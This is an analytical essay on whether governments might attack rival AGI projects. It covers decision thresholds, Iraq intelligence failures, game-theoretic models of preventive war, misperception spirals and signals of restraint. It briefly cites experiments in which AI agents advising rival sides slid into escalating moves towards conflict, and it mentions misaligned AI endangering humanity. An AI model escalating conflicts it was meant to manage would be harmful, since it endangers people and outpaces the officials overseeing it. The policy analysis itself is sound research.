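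Fearon suggests asking what AGI could not do. For example, it could not predict which way an army would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private. He also doubts that it could reliably protect a country from nuclear retaliation, since an enemy could smuggle in bombs instead of firing missiles. If he is right, it would be much harder for a hostile project to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and L would be smaller. But he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own, so his argument gives little reason to think a misaligned project would be less dangerous.

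A more general reply is that an attack may itself increase the risk of extinction. It could start a nuclear war or drive other developers to work faster and in secret. If it raises that risk by d, its cost includes dL, and the rule becomes

p > (C + dL) / (qL).

However large L is, p must then exceed d/q. If the attack would add one percentage point to the risk of extinction and had a 50% chance of success, the government would need to think the project more than 2% likely to be dangerous. If the attack would add five points, the threshold would be 10%.

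The threshold is still low if d is small, and even a terrible war might leave many survivors. The prospect of extinction justifies acting on weaker evidence than governments would normally accept. But p and d are both guesses, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% one. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty about AGI could increase the pressure for preventive action, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

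### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

Intelligence agencies made both kinds of mistake about Iraq. They underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, inspectors found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly with electromagnetic separators of a kind the Manhattan Project had used. Western analysts had not expected anyone to return to such an old and inefficient method. The case fits Arnold's warning that observers of AI may watch the wrong things and make both errors.

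In 2002, American agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear programme. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported.

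The earlier surprise helped cause the later one. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, Silberman told reporters that the agencies had relied on assumptions from 1991. Because Iraq had deceived inspectors before, analysts could read a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. British analysts also leaned towards worst-case estimates.

But old assumptions cannot fully explain why the estimates changed when they did. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out that the same agencies, with the same managers and methods, had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001. In 2002 they suddenly claimed much more, and with much more certainty. It also quotes a senior intelligence officer, who said the Energy Department's position on the nuclear programme had "made sense politically but not substantively". One analyst said the department did not want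 to contradict the nuclear claim just before a war.

One way to guard against this, under the decision rule, is for analysts to estimate p from the evidence alone and for leaders to account for the stakes when they choose the threshold. If analysts raise their estimate because a missed threat would be terrible, and leaders then lower the threshold for the same reason, the stakes are counted twice. If the evidence supports 15% and the threshold is 22%, an analyst who rounds up to 25% "to be safe" moves the estimate past the threshold and in effect makes the decision to attack.

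More observers would not necessarily have prevented the mistake about Iraq's weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* says that the world's three best intelligence services could not provide information accurate enough to justify acting without an imminent threat. An agency assessing the alignment of a secret AI system would have even less information.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes also show that it can be unclear whether a target is civilian or military. According to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, many of the targeted programmes in his study were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. They may still have been dangerous, since a government can use a civilian programme to prepare for a military one. An AI company that serves ordinary customers could present the same problem.

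### Attacking without proof

A government can attack a harmless target even if it reasons correctly from what it knows. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in weapons and a rival that can attack before the investment pays off. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the threat of attack deters the state from investing. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons once they are finished. Its rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

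In a simplified version of the game, most such attacks could be mistaken. Suppose the rival has no evidence either way and attacks only if the chance of a secret project exceeds 22%. If the state starts secret projects less often than that, it can start more without being attacked. If it starts them more often, the rival always attacks. The rate therefore settles at 22%, so 78% of the rival's attacks hit a harmless target.

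*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds the passage of time by modelling a nuclear programme that moves from an early stage to a late one and then to a finished weapon, with some luck at each step. The observer occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached, and prefers to wait until a weapon seems imminent before attacking. Bad luck in what the observer learns and when can lead to either a surprise weapon or a mistaken war.

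In this model, suspicion grows when there is no news. Bas and Coe derive the probability that a programme has reached the late stage after i periods without information. If the programme has a chance ε of moving from the early to the late stage in each period, and a chance λ of moving from the late stage to a weapon, that probability is

S / ((1 − ε)^i + S), where S = ε × Σ (1 − ε)^(i − j) × (1 − λ)^j, summed from j = 1 to i.

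With ε = 10% and λ = 20% a month, the estimate rises as follows.

| Months without news | Probability that the programme is at the late stage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 12 | 38% |
| many years | 44% |

An observer who would attack at a 22% probability that the programme had moved past the early stage would do so after four months of silence. With a threshold of 40%, the observer would attack after sixteen months. In either case, the programme would more often than not still be at the early stage. One reliable report that it was still at that stage would reset the estimated probability to zero, so a developer with nothing to hide could gain a lot by letting inspectors in regularly.

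Historical evidence gives the model some support. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises Bas and Coe's analysis of 219 cases. States attacked in about 6% of cases where intelligence estimates put success less than four years away, and in 1.9% where it seemed further off. They were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider attacking when success seemed near. The attack rates imply at most about 13 attacks, so a few more or fewer could change that comparison considerably.

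In this model, an observer who often learns that a programme is at an early stage will feel safe enough to wait, and the programme may then finish before the next report. Bas and Coe therefore warn that better monitoring could encourage some states to seek nuclear weapons. For AI, this risk would be greatest if a project could go from ordinary research to a dangerous system between two inspections.

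The observer's task is also harder with AI than in either model. Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns immediately when a state acquires nuclear weapons, but a company could finish a dangerous AI system without outsiders knowing. Both models concern governments that deliberately seek an advantage and can weigh the risk of being attacked. The developers of a misaligned project may think it is safe, in which case a threat against dangerous projects would not make them stop.

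## How do rivals misread each other's intentions?

Rival governments are usually both trying to work out what the other's AI project is for. Each adjusts its plans to what it thinks the other intends, so mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one can help make it dangerous.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why even peaceful states can come to fear each other. No world government protects them, and the steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. A country that buys tanks to defend its border could also use them to invade. Its neighbours cannot be sure what its leaders intend, so they buy tanks too.

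Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued that how strong the security dilemma is depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether outsiders can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

| | Defence is easier | Attack is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look different | safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | aggressors reveal themselves, but their targets must be ready |
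| Preparations look alike | states alarm each other, but modest forces can keep both safe | most dangerous: every precaution looks like a threat, and striking first pays |

Civilian and military AI preparations look very much alike. A country can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions, model proteins and design weapons without any change to the building. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that civilian and military AI often work identically, so an inspector would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. This could help with AI that armies openly use, but a company trying to build superintelligence might have no military product to label.

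It is less clear whether AI favours attack. James Fearon guesses that it would favour defence in land warfare, because better targeting would expose troops advancing across open ground. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects themselves are currently easier to attack than to protect, because data centres are huge, most laboratories have lax security and chip supply chains are fragile. If they are right, AI projects belong in the most dangerous cell in the table.

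Jervis also argued that states cooperate more readily when they would lose little by trusting the wrong partner. Suppose two countries would both prefer mutual restraint (worth 4 to each) to racing while the other holds back (3) or to a mutual race (1). A country that holds back while its rival races loses L. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than

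(1 + L) / (2 + L).

If L, the harm from falling behind, is zero, a country needs only a 50% chance that its rival will hold back to justify holding back itself. If L is 8, it needs to be 90% confident, and if L is 98, it needs to be 99% confident. Two governments that sincerely want restraint may therefore still race if each believes that falling behind would be ruinous.

### Seeing a plan where there is none

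In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described several mistakes leaders commonly make about each other. They tend to see a rival as more centralised and better coordinated than it is, and to interpret accidents and the work of separate groups as parts of one plan.

Chinese military researchers seem to have misread AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that learned to play the board game Go better than any human. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes research by Xiao (2025), who found that they consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by an American company, and a Go program was an unlikely tool of national policy. Still, the link was not absurd, because governments can take over private technology in an emergency, and the Pentagon has since given Anthropic, Google,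 OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million.

Americans may make the same mistake about China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mixture that is still developing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) similarly objects that talk of a race oversimplifies the two countries' different goals. An American analyst who assumes that China is racing for superintelligence could see a data centre built to serve factories and hospitals as part of that race.

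The CNAS report could itself alarm Beijing. It recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A Chinese official who saw AlphaGo as a state project might read these recommendations as American policy, even though the US government ignores much of the advice it gets from Washington's many think tanks.

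### Assuming that good intentions are obvious

Leaders who know that they mean no harm often assume that their rivals know it too, so they tend to interpret a frightened reaction as hostility. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to a crisis. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States.

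American AI companies could cause similar fear even while believing their work will benefit everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia, for example. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, adds that reputations change slowly. Foreign audiences can nearly always find some word or deed that confirms their suspicions, and they trust deeds over words when the two conflict.

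Writers on MAIM disagree about which side is the aggressor. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Two rival governments are unlikely to agree about a real case if scholars in one country can disagree about a hypothetical one.

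Governments can also misjudge whether a rival would attack to stop their AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, worry that the United States might mistake a genuine Chinese threat for a bluff. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Conversely, American officials might prepare for an attack that China never considered, because, as Mueller suggests, its leaders may be content to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it.

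### A spiral, step by step

These mistakes can feed on each other. Suppose that country A has an AI project and no wish to dominate anybody.

1. A discovers foreign hackers inside its leading AI company. It moves the next training run to a fortified site, disconnects the site from the internet and stops publishing details.
2. Country B can no longer follow the project or easily sabotage it. Its analysts ask why anyone would fortify a harmless laboratory, and suspect a bid for dominance.
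3. B demands an inspection. A fears that the inspectors would collect targets for an attack, and refuses.
4. B secretly gains access to the power grid that supplies the site, so that it can switch the project off if necessary.
5. A discovers the intrusion. It cannot tell whether B is spying or preparing to attack, so it assumes the worst, copies its model to other sites and drops some safety tests to finish sooner.
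6. B notices the hurry and concludes that it was right all along.

Both governments have taken precautions that seemed reasonable to them. But B mistook a careful project for a dangerous one, and its reaction has helped make that project reckless.

Suppose B thinks it 10% likely that A seeks dominance, and believes that a country that seeks dominance is three times as likely to fortify its laboratory as one that doesn't. When A fortifies its laboratory, B's estimate rises to 25%. If A then refuses an inspection and hurries its project, and B treats each step as equally strong evidence, the estimate rises to 50% and then 75%. But almost any country would refuse inspectors and hurry if it felt threatened, so B's estimate should have stayed near 25%.

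B could avoid this mistake by asking how an innocent country would have responded to what B had just done. This is harder when several agencies are involved, because the analysts who notice A's hurry may not know that their own country's hackers caused it.

Using AI to advise governments might speed up the spiral. *AI as Strategist* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents made strategy for rival sides. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could fall into moves and countermoves that led towards conflict. The results suggest a future in which such agents make dozens of moves a day, too fast for officials to ask what each one meant.

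Reassuring a rival can also be a mistake. Jervis contrasted spirals, in which threats provoke a frightened state, with cases in which a determined aggressor sees concessions as weakness, as Hitler did in the 1930s. If a rival wants dominance, patience gives it time to succeed. The right response therefore depends on the rival's intentions, which other states cannot observe directly.

### War without any misreading

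In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a large shift in power can lead to war even if rivals know everything about each other's strength and intentions. Patell and Guest apply his argument to AI.

A rising state may sincerely offer to share its gains, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep the bargain, because nothing will force it to once it is strong enough to take everything. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it still can.

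Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 today and 9 over the rest of the future. B has a 30% chance of winning a war now, which would give it everything, and fighting would cost it 1. War is therefore worth

0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.

If A's AI project will soon leave B powerless, A can credibly offer B at most all of today's share, which is worth 1. B does better by fighting, although it will probably lose. If B's chance of winning would fall only to 25%, B could still threaten war later, and that threat would be worth 0.25 × 9 − 1 = 1.25. A could then offer up to 2.25 in total, which is enough to keep the peace. In this example, B does better by fighting now if its future chance of winning would fall below about 22%.

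B could attack even if it does not believe that A is hostile, as long as it believes that A will become overwhelmingly strong and that nobody can guarantee how A will behave then. Better intelligence about intentions could therefore fail to prevent an attack, because evidence that A's present leaders are decent would not guarantee A's later behavior.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this logic to argue against a US race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put their survival first. Anyone who accepts both assumptions should also expect rivals to consider war to prevent it, which makes racing dangerous.

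The cost of war weakens the argument. If fighting cost B more than 2 in the example, B would accept today's share rather than fight. Nuclear weapons make wars between great powers extremely costly. If Fearon is right to doubt that AGI would overcome nuclear deterrence, the shift in power would also be smaller than people fear. But B's leaders will act on the shift they expect, which may be larger than the real one.

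### Can a state prove that it will show restraint?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. A promise alone is easy to make, so they consider four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later, and only if it breaks its word | a public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | voters may not mind, and other states may be too weak to punish it |
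| Sunk cost | now, whatever it does later | paying to mobilise troops | an aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | later, whatever it does | maintaining a base abroad | an aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | now, with some returned for good behaviour | leaving assets with a third party | the deposit may be too small, or the state may seize it back |

A numerical example compares the first two rows. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would leave either of them 20 worse off. To avoid the war, the restrained state would accept a loss of up to 20 to send a convincing signal. The aggressive state would accept a loss of up to 120, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. A rival that sees either state accept a loss of 20 therefore can't tell which kind it is. A penalty for breaking a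 promise could restrain the aggressive state, but only if the penalty was at least 100, the value of dominance to that state.

Patell and Guest call the first obstacle to such signals the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may not matter to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. If its economy grew tenfold, a deposit worth 10% of its original annual output would be worth only 1% of its new output. Other countries' disapproval may also stop mattering once the state no longer needs them.

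The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change after it makes a promise. A president who sincerely promises restraint may leave office before the AI is finished, or may become more ambitious when dominance is within reach. In standard models of signalling, a state is either aggressive or restrained throughout, so promises look more reliable than they are.

One proposed remedy is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that its hosts could seize or destroy them if it attacked anyone. It could also train its AI systems to follow rules that include respect for sovereignty. More speculatively, it could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or that stop working outside a certain area. A rival would still need to know that the United States had no other chips, models or weapons without these limits,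 and Patell and Guest acknowledge that this would be extremely difficult to prove.

A signal of restraint can also alarm the rival it is meant to reassure. If the Pentagon tightened oversight of secret AI weapons, that rival might infer that such weapons were nearly ready.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what to expect. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy their government. The combined risk is 12.5%. If American restraint lowers the last probability to 30%, the combined risk falls to 7.5%. That could prevent an attack if the leaders would attack only when the risk exceeded 10%, even though they would still distrust the United States.

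Oscar Delaney of IAPS thinks such commitments could help only a little. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it after it gained a decisive advantage. This is a strong objection to commitments that must last forever, but China might need the United States to show restraint for only a few years while it catches up.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

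Published estimates seem to disagree widely, partly because they describe different events.

| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Burdette and Demelash | preventive war over AGI | low probability |
| IAPS | China's attacks or threats delay American AI by at least six months, and the United States backs down | about 25% |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | escalation between rational states that do not cooperate | "unavoidable" |

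Burdette and Demelash based their estimate on three scenarios and repeat it in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They expect a state to attack more readily when it is protecting its own monopoly, perhaps because a government that already has AGI knows its value, while one that is falling behind may still doubt that it matters. If they are right, the leader in the race would be the most likely to judge a weaker rival's project dangerous and attack it.

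Delaney's estimate of a 25% chance of disruption is the product of three guesses. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The attacks he considers range from hacking to nuclear strikes, with the milder ones much more likely, so the estimate is compatible with a low chance of war. Lowering each guess by ten percentage points would cut the result to 15%, and adding ten points to each would raise it to 39%.

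The same guesses imply a 17% chance that China seriously disrupts American AI and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This is the outcome most likely to escalate, though Delaney does not single it out.

All these estimates depend on what leaders come to believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI concluded from the RAND research that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would hardly be safer, since they might then learn the truth suddenly in a crisis. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, considers a long period of uncertainty the main danger. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable because everyone would know what to expect. Transparency would help with the spiral described above, but speed would leave less time to correct a mistake.

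### Resilience instead of threats

Rehman and colleagues object that MAIM would make misreading more likely. Each side would watch the other's AI for a moment of danger that nobody can define, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Michael Mazarr, one of those colleagues, offers an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI development, and make its society and data centres better able to survive an attack. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace came from each side's ability to retaliate after being hit, and a policy of striking first would have undermined it.

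*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack on weak evidence and can wait for better information.

Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance leaves a rival helpless. Early in 2026 he predicted that a series of smaller AI emergencies might begin within months, and the attack on Hugging Face in July fits that prediction. But the attack does not show that larger changes will also be gradual, and AISI's cyberattack tests show that a single generation of models can bring a large jump in capability.

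Hendrycks and Khoja answer these critics as they answered Arnold, arguing that the dangers come from the race itself, with or without MAIM. Powell's argument supports them, because a large enough shift in power is dangerous even when rivals understand each other. But a doctrine can affect how officials interpret what they see. A doctrine that treats a fortified data centre as a sign of aggression will produce more false alarms than one that treats it as a sensible precaution.

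The two strategies could also clash. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure. Mueller thinks most such protection would not make a rival insecure, because it adds little offensive power. That is true if the rival fears an army, but one that relies on being able to sabotage a superintelligence project would see the same protection as a threat, much as the superpowers once saw missile defence. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice while China reasoned as Hendrycks and Khoja do, the two governments could take the first two steps of the spiral without either wanting a fight.

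The two governments could at least tell each other in advance what they are building and why. According to CNAS, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Talks cannot solve Powell's problem, and inspections would make the explanations easier to believe. But an explanation given before construction starts is more believable than one given after satellites have found the site, which will sound like an excuse.
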